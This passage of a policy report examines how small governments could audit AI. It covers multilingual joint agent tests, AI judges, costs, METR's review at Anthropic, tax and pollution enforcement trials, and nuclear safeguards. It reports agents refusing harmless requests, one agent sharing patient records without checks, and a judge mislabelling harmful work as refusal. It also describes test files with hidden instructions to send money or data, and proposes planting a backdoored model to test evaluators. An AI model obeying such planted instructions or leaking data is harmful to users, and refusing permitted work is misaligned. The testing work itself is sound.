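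In the second exercise, in February 2025, members tested two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They wrote or translated 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to defeat safeguards. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the automatic scores looked fairly similar across languages, but native speakers who read the answers found scoring errors in several languages, especially those with less training material, such as Telugu and Farsi. Britain also led cybersecurity tests, and the results were quicker to review because members had agreed on prompts and software at the start.

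The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents instead of chatbots. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information that the members ran in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Agent A was a large model available only through its developer, and agent B was a smaller one with published weights. Two other models, C and D, scored the agents' work, as did native speakers.

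In some tasks, the user directly asked the agent to do harm, for example by finding a fake passport. In others, the user wanted something harmless, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. A third kind of task was easy to mishandle, such as posting a set of messages when one contained a password. The agents used simulated tools, so they never transferred real money.

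Singapore ran the tests and sent the results to the other members with scoring instructions. France supplied 13 fraud tasks from an existing benchmark. Kenya wrote 10 new fraud tasks, covering schemes such as phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. Its institute also handled the Kiswahili part of the exercise and helped analyse a separate set of cybersecurity tests.

| | Average across languages | Kiswahili |
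|---|---|---|
| Tasks agent A passed | 46% | 51% |
| Tasks agent B passed | 23% | 20% |
| Disagreement between judge C and people | 23% | 38% |
| Disagreement between judge D and people | 28% | 42% |

The Kiswahili pass rates are within the margin of error of the averages, so the exercise gives no sign that either agent was less safe in Kiswahili than in other languages. But the AI judges were much less reliable in Kiswahili. (The 38 and 42 percent figures come from Kenya's appendix. The main text gives slightly lower maximums for any language, 36 and 41 percent, without explanation.) Without Kiswahili speakers, the network could not have known how many of the Kiswahili scores were wrong.

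Agent A refused 25 of the 64 openly fraudulent requests in Kiswahili, and agent B refused 12. A passed all 13 fraud tasks with a hidden instruction, and B passed none. B replied wholly or partly in English in about a quarter of its tasks. The Kenyan reviewers noticed that A, the safer agent, would share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking or whether the patients had agreed.

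An agent could fail a task without doing anything dangerous, either by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use the tools. In English, the agents could not complete about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. Each agent attempted each task only once. The percentages describe a generation of models that developers have since replaced, but an auditor today would still have to separate incompetence from unsafe behaviour.

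The cybersecurity tests used 119 hacking puzzles and two other models. Faults in the test computers affected between 13 and 40 percent of the puzzles the models failed. An auditor who read only the final scores would have mistaken some of these faults for a lack of hacking skill.

NAAIMES completed its guidance a year later, in July 2026. The guidance covers agents only briefly, and the members plan to address them next. It leaves open which steps a poorly funded evaluator could safely skip. However, UK AISI's summary of principles that the members agreed earlier in 2026 lists quality checks, such as reading transcripts, as necessary even when resources are limited.

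### What a small team can add

Developers publish little about how their models behave in smaller languages. Agent A's developer described the model as multilingual without saying which languages it supported, and agent B officially supported only three of the nine languages. A local team can test a language the developer may never have checked, and will notice when an answer is rude, evasive or subtly wrong.

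They also know how people in their country get cheated. A developer in California may test whether a model will write a phishing email that poses as an American bank, but is less likely to test a false notice about a school bursary or a message from someone posing as a village chief. Ten such tasks are too few to measure a failure rate to within 30 percentage points, but one clear failure may be enough for the developer to fix the problem.

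Local services are even better subjects for joint tests. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that evaluators should test the finished application as well as the model, because people encounter the risks in the application. A bank that builds a customer assistant on a foreign model adds its own instructions and data, and sometimes lets the assistant move money. The developer never sees most of this. The bank, unlike the developer, has a local licence, so its regulator can demand a test account, the assistant's instructions and a record of complaints. A market state therefore has more access to the application than to the model, and can often get a fault fixed without a dispute with a foreign company.

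Weapons risks are harder to test for. To judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, an auditor needs biologists who can recognise a correct and dangerous answer, secure premises, and usually a version of the model without its safeguards. The most informative studies compare people using the model with people using only internet search. NAAIMES leaves expert assessments and such comparisons out of its guidance for new evaluators. The better test questions are also secret, for good reason, so a small institute may be unable to obtain them however good its staff are. It would do better to rely on another authority's results for these risks.

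A government can use testers it doesn't employ. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes tests developed by governments alone, by governments with contractors, by third parties with grants, and by AI companies. A grant to a university's language department may produce better local tasks than a new government office could. But someone in government has to choose which risk to test for, keep the tasks from leaking, and understand the results.

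### Costs, free tools and AI judges

The testing software is free. UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot send tasks to a model, record its answers and organise the scoring, and both include many public benchmarks. Governments sponsor both programs, so an auditor does not have to rely on an AI company for the basic tools.

Companies charge for their models by the token, at prices that differ widely between models. The estimates here use a round average of $5 per million tokens for illustration. If an agent uses 50,000 tokens on each of 156 tasks, the run costs $39, and an AI judge that reads all the transcripts costs about the same. Two people who each spend ten minutes on every transcript need 52 hours in total. At $15 an hour, they cost $780, about ten times as much as the run and the AI judge together.

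Long tasks can cost far more. In the cybersecurity tests, each model had ten attempts at each of 119 puzzles and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At the assumed price, the maximum cost is nearly $15,000 per model. But Seah and colleagues found that success rates levelled off before one million tokens and that running more than five attempts made the results little more certain. Limiting each puzzle to five attempts of one million tokens reduces the maximum to about $3,000. Newer models may make better use of long attempts, so an auditor should try a few tasks at different limits before adopting the lower ones.

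People are the main expense, so an auditor can save money by having an AI judge score the answers. The auditor can correct for the judge's mistakes by having people score a random sample. Suppose the judge passes 60 percent of 2,000 answers. People score 200 of them and pass 45 percent, whereas the judge passed 62 percent of the same 200. Subtracting this 17-point gap from 60 gives a corrected pass rate of 43 percent.

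The correction removes the judge's bias but may save little work. If the judge and the people disagree on a quarter of the answers, about the average in the 2025 exercise, the margin of error is 7 points, the same as the people's 200 scores would give without the judge. A more refined calculation, which gives a poor judge less weight, narrows the margin to about 6 points. If the judge and the people disagree on only 5 percent of the answers, the margin falls below 4 points, and people would need to score nearly 700 answers to match that on their own.

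Today's models are probably better judges than those of 2025. An auditor can check this for a given language in about a week by having two speakers score 200 answers. Some disagreement will remain because people also disagree with each other. For example, the human scorers in 2025 could not always agree on whether an agent should send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

AI is more clearly useful for finding failures than for counting them. An AI judge can screen every transcript and flag the suspicious ones, so a person needs to read only those and a random sample of the rest. The sample helps catch failures the judge misses, since the 2025 judges were mostly too lenient. One identified that an agent had begun a harmful task but still labelled the result an outright refusal. AI can also draft translations, though reviewers had to correct the Hindi translations heavily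 even after several rounds of better instructions.

The best judge model may come from the company under audit. It could share the blind spots of the product it grades, and the company could see the test questions or change the judge between audits. An auditor can avoid most of these problems by running another developer's open-weight model on rented chips. That model may be less accurate, since in 2025 the smaller open judge disagreed with people more often than the large closed one. If people check a sample of its judgments, the auditor can measure the loss of accuracy and decide whether independence is worth it. A cheaper compromise is to use two judges from competing companies and have people read every answer on which the judges differ.

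### When access runs out before skill

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows that even a highly skilled auditor depends heavily on the developer. Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

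METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which amounts to only about half a year's work for one person. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

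Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models ruled out that argument. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

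Outsiders can check only part of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. A foreign regulator reading the assessment therefore learns METR's conclusions but has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

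More training would not help that regulator see the missing pages. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena them, and the European Commission could use its power to demand information. A state with a small market has no comparable means. It could ask for a confidential briefing, but would have little to offer in return.

Auditors need skill as well as access. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh it. An inexperienced team with the same access might have learned only the company's explanation.

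The arrangement also depended on the goodwill of Anthropic, which invited METR in and could have declined. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from the companies it examines but accepts access and free tokens from them. A government that pays for its own tokens and tests through its own accounts sees less, but no company can stop it from publishing what it finds.

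### The minimum for a useful audit

The figures below are estimates based on the same salaries and expert fees as the budget for checking compute. The first column is for a government that runs its own black-box audits twice a year. The second is for one that contributes to joint tests, much as Kenya did, while a partner runs the models.

| | Own audits | Share in joint tests |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Three full-time posts: a test engineer, an analyst who knows statistics, and one post split between a lawyer and a fraud specialist; part-time language reviewers | One official; part-time translators and reviewers |
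| Tools | Inspect or Moonshot, ordinary computers, paid access to models, secure storage | An office computer and secure storage |
| Powers | Test without the developer's permission; get test accounts and complaint records from local firms; require written answers; publish findings | Share tasks and results with partners; publish findings |
| Yearly cost | About $270,000 | About $80,000 |

In each of its two rounds, the larger unit would test three models or applications on 300 tasks in two languages, with three attempts at each task. Two people would review one of the three attempts, which would take 600 hours a round and cost $18,000 a year. Salaries for the three posts would come to $180,000. The other costs are $30,000 for 20 days of outside experts, $15,000 for model use with a generous allowance for failed runs, $12,000 for equipment, and $15,000 for travel and training. If the three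 posts cost twice as much, the total would rise from $270,000 to $450,000.

The smaller budget is $60,000 for the official, $10,000 for translators and reviewers, and $10,000 for travel. It is enough only if a partner is willing to do the technical work. The third joint exercise had 70 named contributors from nine institutes, so a country that sends one official will not set the agenda. But it can make sure that the tests include its language and the kinds of fraud common there.

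Neither budget would cover weapons tests, an inspection of a developer's records or a lawsuit. The results also go out of date, because a developer may change a model between rounds without announcing it. The unit should therefore keep a few dozen of its most revealing tasks and rerun them every month. At the prices assumed here, running 50 tasks on three models would cost less than $100 each time, including an AI judge, and a person would need to check only the answers that had changed between pass and fail.

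## Field experiments on tax collection and pollution audits

A small government could afford a few AI inspectors, but hiring them would achieve little if companies didn't change their behavior. Frontier AI rules are too new to show whether companies would. Economists have measured the effect of enforcement on taxes and pollution, where several governments changed how they treated some taxpayers or firms but not others.

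In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who gets the treatment, so the treated and untreated groups differ at the start only by chance. Researchers ran such trials in Denmark, Chile and India. In Ecuador, Indonesia and Pakistan they used quasi-experiments, which rely on differences that an official decision or a tax rule had already created. Quasi-experiments are weaker evidence because something other than the treatment may explain the result.

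### Records that someone else keeps

A tax office can check a salary more easily than a plumber's cash income, because the employer reports the salary too. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom were randomly chosen for a thorough audit. The study found little evasion except on the small share of income that nobody else had reported, according to *No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015). Denmark's tax office is strong, but it handled both kinds of income, so its general competence doesn't explain the difference in evasion.

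Pomeranz ran two trials with the tax authority in Chile, where firms pay a 19 percent value-added tax (VAT) on their sales minus the cost of their inputs. A shop that buys from a wholesaler wants a receipt because it lowers the shop's tax bill. The receipt also documents the wholesaler's sale. A household gets no deduction, so it has no reason to ask for a receipt. The shop can therefore hide its sales to households more easily than the wholesaler can hide its sales to the shop.

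In the first trial, the authority told about 102,000 randomly chosen firms by letter that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Another 306,600 firms got no letter. The firms that got the letter paid more VAT immediately, but the increase was much smaller on sales to other firms than on sales to consumers.

The smaller increase suggests that receipts were already deterring firms from hiding sales. An auditor can detect a hidden sale more easily if the buyer has a receipt, so if firms had been hiding sales with and without receipts equally, the threat of an audit should have had more effect on those with receipts.

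The second trial covered 5,600 very small firms suspected of evasion. The authority warned a random half that an audit was coming. The warned firms' suppliers then paid more VAT, but their customers did not. This fits the incentives, since a firm that expects an audit will insist on receipts for its purchases, which exposes its suppliers' sales. The authority could identify a firm's trading partners only by auditing it, and it managed to audit only 1,527 firms, so the result rests on about a quarter of the sample.

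Most Chilean firms kept their records in handwritten books, which officials saw only during an audit. The receipts still discouraged evasion, so a weak administration may not need to collect every record as long as somebody keeps it. But Pomeranz considers it misleading to call VAT "self-enforcing". Among the suspected firms, the receipts had little effect until an audit seemed likely.

A cloud company's bill is like a VAT receipt. The company wants to charge for every chip-hour and the customer doesn't want to pay for hours it did not use, so neither would let the other misstate the total by much. A host state could require both to keep their records for several years and inspect only a few of those records each year. This would not work for a developer that trains models in its own data centre, because there is no seller to contradict its records.

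Large organisations also find it harder to keep false records because, as a VoxDev review of tax research explains, a firm cannot easily persuade many employees and business partners to go along with a false figure. A frontier developer has many employees and partners, but most of them live outside the countries that might want to question them.

### When officials can check only half the account

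Ecuador's tax authority began using third-party reporting on a large scale in 2011. It compared the revenue on each firm's tax return with the total reported by the firm's customers, banks and credit card companies, then sent almost 8,000 notices asking firms to correct their returns. The authority chose which firms to notify, so this was not a randomised trial. But *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compares each firm's original return with its amended one. Because the notices concerned past years, any change was in the firm's reporting and not in its business.

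The tax authority had found a discrepancy for every firm it notified, but only 10 to 20 percent of the firms filed an amended return. Some notices never reached the right person, and legal constraints made it hard for the authority to prosecute firms that ignored them. Most firms apparently concluded that little would happen to them.

When the notice stated the exact amount, firms that corrected their revenue raised it by 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. But they raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue. They most often added to "Other Administrative Costs", which officials would find hard to check.

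The paper illustrates the effect on tax collection with a sample notice to a firm that had declared $190,500 in revenue, while the authority had calculated $255,300. Ecuadorian firms give 15 percent of their profits to employees and pay 25 percent tax on the rest.

| | Firm adds the full $64,800 and no costs | Firm responds at the average rates |
|---|---|---|
| Added revenue | $64,800 | $60,300 |
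| Added costs | $0 | $57,900 |
| Added profit | $64,800 | $2,400 |
| Added tax | $13,770 | $510 |

Some of the added costs may have been genuine. Carrillo and colleagues explain that officials tended to audit firms with unusually low profit rates, so a firm that hid sales had a reason to hide some of its costs to keep its profit rate looking normal. Once it had to admit the sales, it could report those costs too. They doubt that honest mistakes explain the pattern, because more than half of the discrepancies exceeded $50,000 and 28 percent of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue.

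In a policy brief based on a 2014 version of the study, Carrillo and colleagues conclude that third-party reporting alone is unlikely to raise much more tax in low-income economies. It could become useful as it covers more transactions and as officials get better at checking the entries it leaves out.

Compute thresholds have the same weakness. Suppose a cloud bill shows that a developer used 10 million H100-hours. At typical efficiency, 7 million are enough to cross the EU's threshold. The developer replies that 4 million of the hours went on failed experiments and safety tests, which the European Commission doesn't count, so the remaining 6 million fall below the threshold. An official with only the bill cannot tell whether this is true. The developer could then use excluded compute the way firms in Ecuador used "Other Administrative Costs".

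A regulator could make this harder by requiring developers to label each large job when it starts, before they know which hours they will want to exclude. Officials could then check a few labels against the jobs' records, ideally with an engineer's help.

In the first round of notices, the authority told firms about a discrepancy but not its size. The firms that responded corrected 36 cents per dollar of the discrepancy. Later rounds stated the amount, and 36 percent of the firms that amended their returns reported exactly that amount. The comparison is rough because the rounds covered different firms and years, but many firms seem to have admitted only what the authority could already prove. An AI regulator should therefore ask for the developer's own figure before revealing what the electricity or cloud records show.

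### More officials for each company

Indonesia changed which tax officials monitored firms, rather than the information those officials had. It moved the largest corporate taxpayers in each region, about 330 firms or 4 percent of the total, into new Medium Taxpayer Offices with many more staff per firm. Basri, Felix and colleagues (2021) found in *Tax Administration versus Tax Rates* that tax revenue from these firms more than doubled.

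They used a method called matched difference-in-differences, which takes the change in tax paid by the firms that moved and subtracts the change at similar firms that stayed in the ordinary offices:

effect = (moved firms after − moved firms before) − (similar firms after − similar firms before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as an economic boom, but not a difference that affected only the firms that moved. In conference slides, Basri and colleagues put the average increase at 128 percent over six years and reported that it grew with time. It could have grown because officials got to know their firms better, or because the firms that moved were growing faster than their matches for other reasons. Imperfect matching is unlikely to explain all of an effect this large, though a lottery would have given a more reliable estimate.

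Basri and colleagues calculated that the new offices raised as much revenue as an 8-percentage-point increase in the top tax rates on all firms would have. Firms report less income when tax rates rise, so revenue grows proportionally less than the rate. The researchers estimate that reported income falls by about 0.58 percent when the share of profit a firm may keep falls by 1 percent. A government that raised its rate from 25 to 33 percent, for example, would collect about 24 percent more revenue, instead of the 32 percent more it would collect if reported income stayed the same.

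This is encouraging for AI regulation, where staff per company is the easiest thing to improve. A five-person unit monitoring three data centres has more staff per site than almost any tax office has per firm. But Indonesia's officials were doing familiar work with ordinary accounts. If a government moved five people without AI training into a new office, they would have plenty of time for each developer but might not know what to ask.

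The new offices also weakened the tendency for larger firms to face more enforcement, which Basri and colleagues describe as an "enforcement tax" on size. Such a tax discourages growth, and a compute threshold makes this problem sharper because a developer gains by staying just below it. A regulator could reduce that incentive by keeping a developer on its list for several years, even if the developer reports less compute for its next model.

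### Rules that give up precision

If officials cannot check the costs companies report, lawmakers can make taxes depend less on those costs. Companies in Pakistan owe either a tax on profits or a tax on turnover (total sales), whichever is larger. Tax experts usually dislike turnover taxes because a company with high sales and thin profits pays too much. *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2015) examines whether reduced evasion could make up for this drawback.

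With illustrative rates of 25 percent on profits and 1 percent on sales, a company owes

tax = max(25% × (sales − costs), 1% × sales)

where "max" means the larger of the two amounts. A company with $1 million in sales and $900,000 in true costs owes $25,000. If it claims $990,000 in costs, the tax on its profits falls to $2,500, but it still owes $10,000 on its sales. At these rates, false costs stop saving tax once they have reduced the reported profit to 4 percent of sales.

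If companies are inflating their costs, many should report a profit rate close to the point where the tax switches from profits to sales. An earlier version of the study, *Production vs Revenue Efficiency With Limited Tax Capacity*, found a large cluster of Pakistani companies there. Honest companies have little reason to gather at that point, since a 1 percent tax on sales barely changes their most profitable level of output. Best and colleagues estimated from the size of the cluster that turnover taxes reduce evasion by up to 60 to 70 percent of corporate income. They inferred this from what companies reported, without audits to confirm how much the companies had hidden.

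The rule is hard on some honest companies. A grocery chain with $1 million in sales and $20,000 in profit would pay $10,000, half its profit. The International Growth Centre's *Taxing to Develop*, a policy brief, calls such taxes "third-best" and argues that in countries that cannot enforce better taxes, the extra revenue may significantly offset the harm.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a similar shortcut in 2024. A multinational company can move profit out of a country by charging its local distributor a high price for goods. To challenge the price, tax officials normally have to learn what independent companies pay in comparable deals, which takes specialists and expensive data. The simplified rule instead gives officials a table of profit margins for routine distributors, sorted by industry, assets and expenses. The table will be wrong for some distributors,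 but a small tax office can use it. Countries could first apply the rule in 2025, so there are no results yet to compare with Pakistan's.

A compute law could use the same device by presuming that 80 percent of a customer's hours on a large cluster went into training one model, unless the developer used its records to prove otherwise. The developer with 10 million H100-hours would then start at 8 million, above the EU's threshold, and would have to prove that 4 million of them did not count. Officials would no longer have to disprove its claim from billing records. But a developer that really had run many failed experiments would have to document them or accept duties meant for a larger model.

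### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

A government without specialists may prefer to make companies hire outside auditors, as Illinois will require of large AI developers from 2027. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced such a system for polluting factories in 1996. Each factory hires a private firm that measures its air and water pollution three times a year and reports to the state's pollution board. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that the auditors routinely made up numbers.

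The board had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its licence. But many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings, because plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about $800.

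Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a two-year trial that covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They changed four things for a randomly chosen half of the plants:

- A lottery assigned the auditor, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
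- In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat checks, and ranged from $700 to $1,050.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect the checks. Auditors under that system had reported 93 percent of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found that 59 percent were over it.

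| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The reports therefore became more truthful because the firms had less financial incentive to lie, rather than because more honest auditors were hired.

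About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are usually spread). The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

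The board's penalties explain why. It issued a closure warning or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants were therefore the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly, and they were the ones that cleaned up. If a regulator never punishes anyone, better audits will probably give it a more accurate record of breaches but do little to reduce them.

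The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and checks do little if plants can still choose auditors known for leniency.

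The researchers estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. Money raised for the study financed the central fund, so a permanent scheme would need a levy on the plants. Two years may also be too short to see whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors.

AI audits have a similar conflict of interest even when the developer doesn't pay the evaluator. An evaluator such as METR, which works inside a company by invitation, has a reason to soften its criticism to be invited back. A law could remove this pressure by having an authority assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers.

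Assigning auditors by lottery would be harder than it was in Gujarat, because few organisations can examine a frontier developer's internal records. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex audits, where the auditor first has to learn the client's books. METR's review of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks, so yearly rotation would waste much of what the auditor had learned.

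Repeat checks would be cheap for black-box tests. If an evaluator has tested a model on 300 tasks, an authority could rerun a random 60 of them for about $15 and have two people read the answers for about $300, at the prices used earlier for joint tests. It should do so before the developer changes the model. An authority cannot repeat an evaluator's work on internal records without the same access, so the evaluator's independence matters most for that work.

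An authority could also test the evaluators with a planted fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. This is practical with AI because engineers can train an open-weight model to give dangerous answers to certain requests, then give the model to each evaluator. The authority would know what fault the evaluators should find and would not need any developer's consent. Evaluators that missed the fault could lose their place in the lottery.

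### Too few developers for a trial

Frontier AI has few of the conditions that made these studies possible. By Epoch AI's count, at least 18 models were above the EU's threshold in May 2026, and a handful of companies made most of them. In a trial with two equal groups and one measurement for each participant, the smallest effect that researchers can reliably detect is about

5.6 / √n

standard deviations, where n is the number of participants. With Gujarat's 473 plants, this is 0.26. With 18 models it is 1.3, about six times the effect on pollution in Gujarat. A regulator could not learn much by treating half of the models differently, and it could not spot a suspicious cluster just below the threshold as researchers did in Pakistan's tax records. It would have to study each case closely instead.

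| What the studies relied on | Host state with large AI sites | Market state |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar firms to compare | A few sites | A few models, but many local firms that use them |
| Records from other parties | Electricity, customs and cloud records | Little about training; complaints from users |
| An agreed unit and limit | Chip-hours and a compute threshold | Failure rates on chosen tasks, with no agreed limit |
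| Penalties within the country | Strong against the site's owner, weaker against its customers | Depends on the developer's sales and local office |

The most serious difference is probably legal reach. The Gujarat board could order a power company to disconnect a plant, and in the year before the trial about 10 percent of the plants lost their utilities at least once. Ecuador's authority sent notices to companies in its own country, and most still ignored them. A developer with no staff or property in a country has even less reason to answer its notices.

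Much of the evidence also comes from small and medium-sized firms. Pomeranz's trials left out Chile's very large firms, and the plants in Gujarat had each reported less than about $2 million in capital investment. Such firms cannot hire a team of lawyers to dispute evidence such as an electricity bill. Indonesia's study covered the largest taxpayers in each region, so it is closer to the case of frontier AI developers in this respect.

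Trials would still be possible on the local firms that build services on foreign models. A country may have hundreds of banks, clinics and shops that use a chatbot and could lose their local licences. A regulator could tell a random half of them that it will test their chatbots for fraud and privacy failures in three months, then test both halves. If the warned firms did better, the government would know roughly how much the threat of a test changes behaviour. It would have to carry out the tests it had announced, since Pomeranz warns that sending letters without doing real audits could eventually damage an authority's credibility.

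## The record of nuclear safeguards in small states

Researchers can't randomly assign countries to treaties, so evidence on whether weak governments keep international promises has to come from treaties already in force. Nuclear safeguards are especially useful because about half of the roughly 190 participating states have almost no nuclear material. For decades, their main task has been to report how little they have, which is roughly what an AI treaty would require of a country without large data centres.

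### The state counts and the agency checks

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna. Under the standard agreement, the state sends an initial report on its uranium, plutonium and thorium, and the agency verifies this inventory. The state then reports changes, which the agency also checks, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024).

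The reports come from a national accounting system, made up of laws, records and the officials who keep them. According to NTI, an American nonprofit, the system tracks the material that a country's sites receive, produce, ship or lose, and adds it up into a national total. In a country with a large nuclear industry, this is a lot of work. In 2025, 2,177 Japanese holders of controlled material filed 4,958 accounting reports, and Japan's own inspectors spent 1,954 person-days on safeguards inspections, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *我が国における令和７年（２０２５年）の保障措置活動の実施結果及び国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026).

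A country without reactors may have only some depleted uranium, which hospitals and engineering firms use to shield radiation sources, and a few jars of uranium compounds in a university store. The official who accounts for this material often handles radiation safety and security as well. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2016) gives such officials the forms they need, with instructions.

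The IAEA checks some countries more closely than others. It estimates how long a state would need to obtain enough material for a bomb, and sorts the possible routes into those that take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. Shorter routes get more frequent and more intensive checks, according to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

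### The small quantities protocol

Most small states have a small quantities protocol, an addition to their safeguards agreement that suspends many of the agreement's procedures. The IAEA wrote the standard text in 1974. A state qualified if it had no nuclear material in a facility, such as a reactor or fuel plant, and its total holdings were below set limits, mainly ten tonnes of natural uranium and one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined.

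Enriched uranium counts towards the kilogram according to how close it is to weapons material. For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, the rule is

counted weight = 5 × actual weight × enrichment²

so 100 kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent counts as 0.8 kilograms. The limit leaves a wide margin, since the IAEA assumes that a first bomb could take as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

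The 1974 text was weak because it suspended the procedures that could show whether a state qualified. The state did not have to send an initial report, and the agency could not send inspectors. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia explain in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* that the agency in effect granted the exemption whenever it had no information that cast doubt on the state's eligibility. The agency normally relies on a state's reports, its own inspections and outside information such as satellite images, but under the 1974 text it had only the outside information.

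In 2005 the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors called the old text of the small quantities protocol a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a new text.

| | 1974 text | 2005 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | States below the limits with no material in a facility | States below the limits with no facility, built or planned |
| Initial report | Suspended | Required |
| Inspections | Suspended | Allowed |
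| Notice of a new facility | Six months before nuclear material enters it | As soon as the government decides to build it |

The modified protocol still spares small states most of the routine work. The US National Nuclear Security Administration's *Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement (CSA) with Modified Small Quantities Protocol (mSQP) Basics* (2020) lists their remaining duties. A state must name a responsible authority and send the IAEA an initial report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that, it must send a yearly summary of imports, exports and other changes, and warn the IAEA before it exceeds the protocol's limits. It must also issue visas to inspectors, who typically give at least a week's notice.

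### Twenty years to replace a text

The Board could not impose the 2005 text, so each state had to accept it separately. The IAEA needs an original letter on paper, usually from the head of state or foreign minister, and several ministries may have to approve it first. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia found that progress often depended on a "safeguards champion", an official or small group who understood the subject and did much of the work.

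From 2013 to 2019, about two states a year gave up the old text, according to the IAEA (2020). In June 2024 the agency announced that it could no longer draw any conclusion about states that kept it. The number of such states fell from 21 at the end of 2023 to 15 a year later and 11 at the end of 2025. Some governments had probably begun the paperwork earlier, and the agency was also offering help, so the announcement may not explain the whole decline. But a treaty body can withhold a favourable finding with almost no resources and without the power to punish anyone.

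By June 2025, 86 states had the revised text. The 13 that still had the old version included Kiribati, Nepal and Yemen, but also two high-income countries, Barbados and Trinidad and Tobago, so poverty alone does not explain the delays.

The agency's strongest finding is that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. A state can receive it only if it has also accepted the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Governments drew it up after learning that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme with an ordinary safeguards agreement in force. The findings for 2025, as Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority summarised them, were:

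| What the state had in force | States | The agency's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol | 75 | All material remained in peaceful use |
| Safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol | 63 | Declared material did; the search for undeclared material continues |
| Safeguards agreement only | 32 | Declared material did |
| Safeguards agreement only (Iran) | 1 | Declared material did at sites that the attacks of June 2025 had not affected; no conclusion for some others |
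| Safeguards agreement with the 1974 exemption | 11 | None |
| Treaty member with no agreement | 3 | None |

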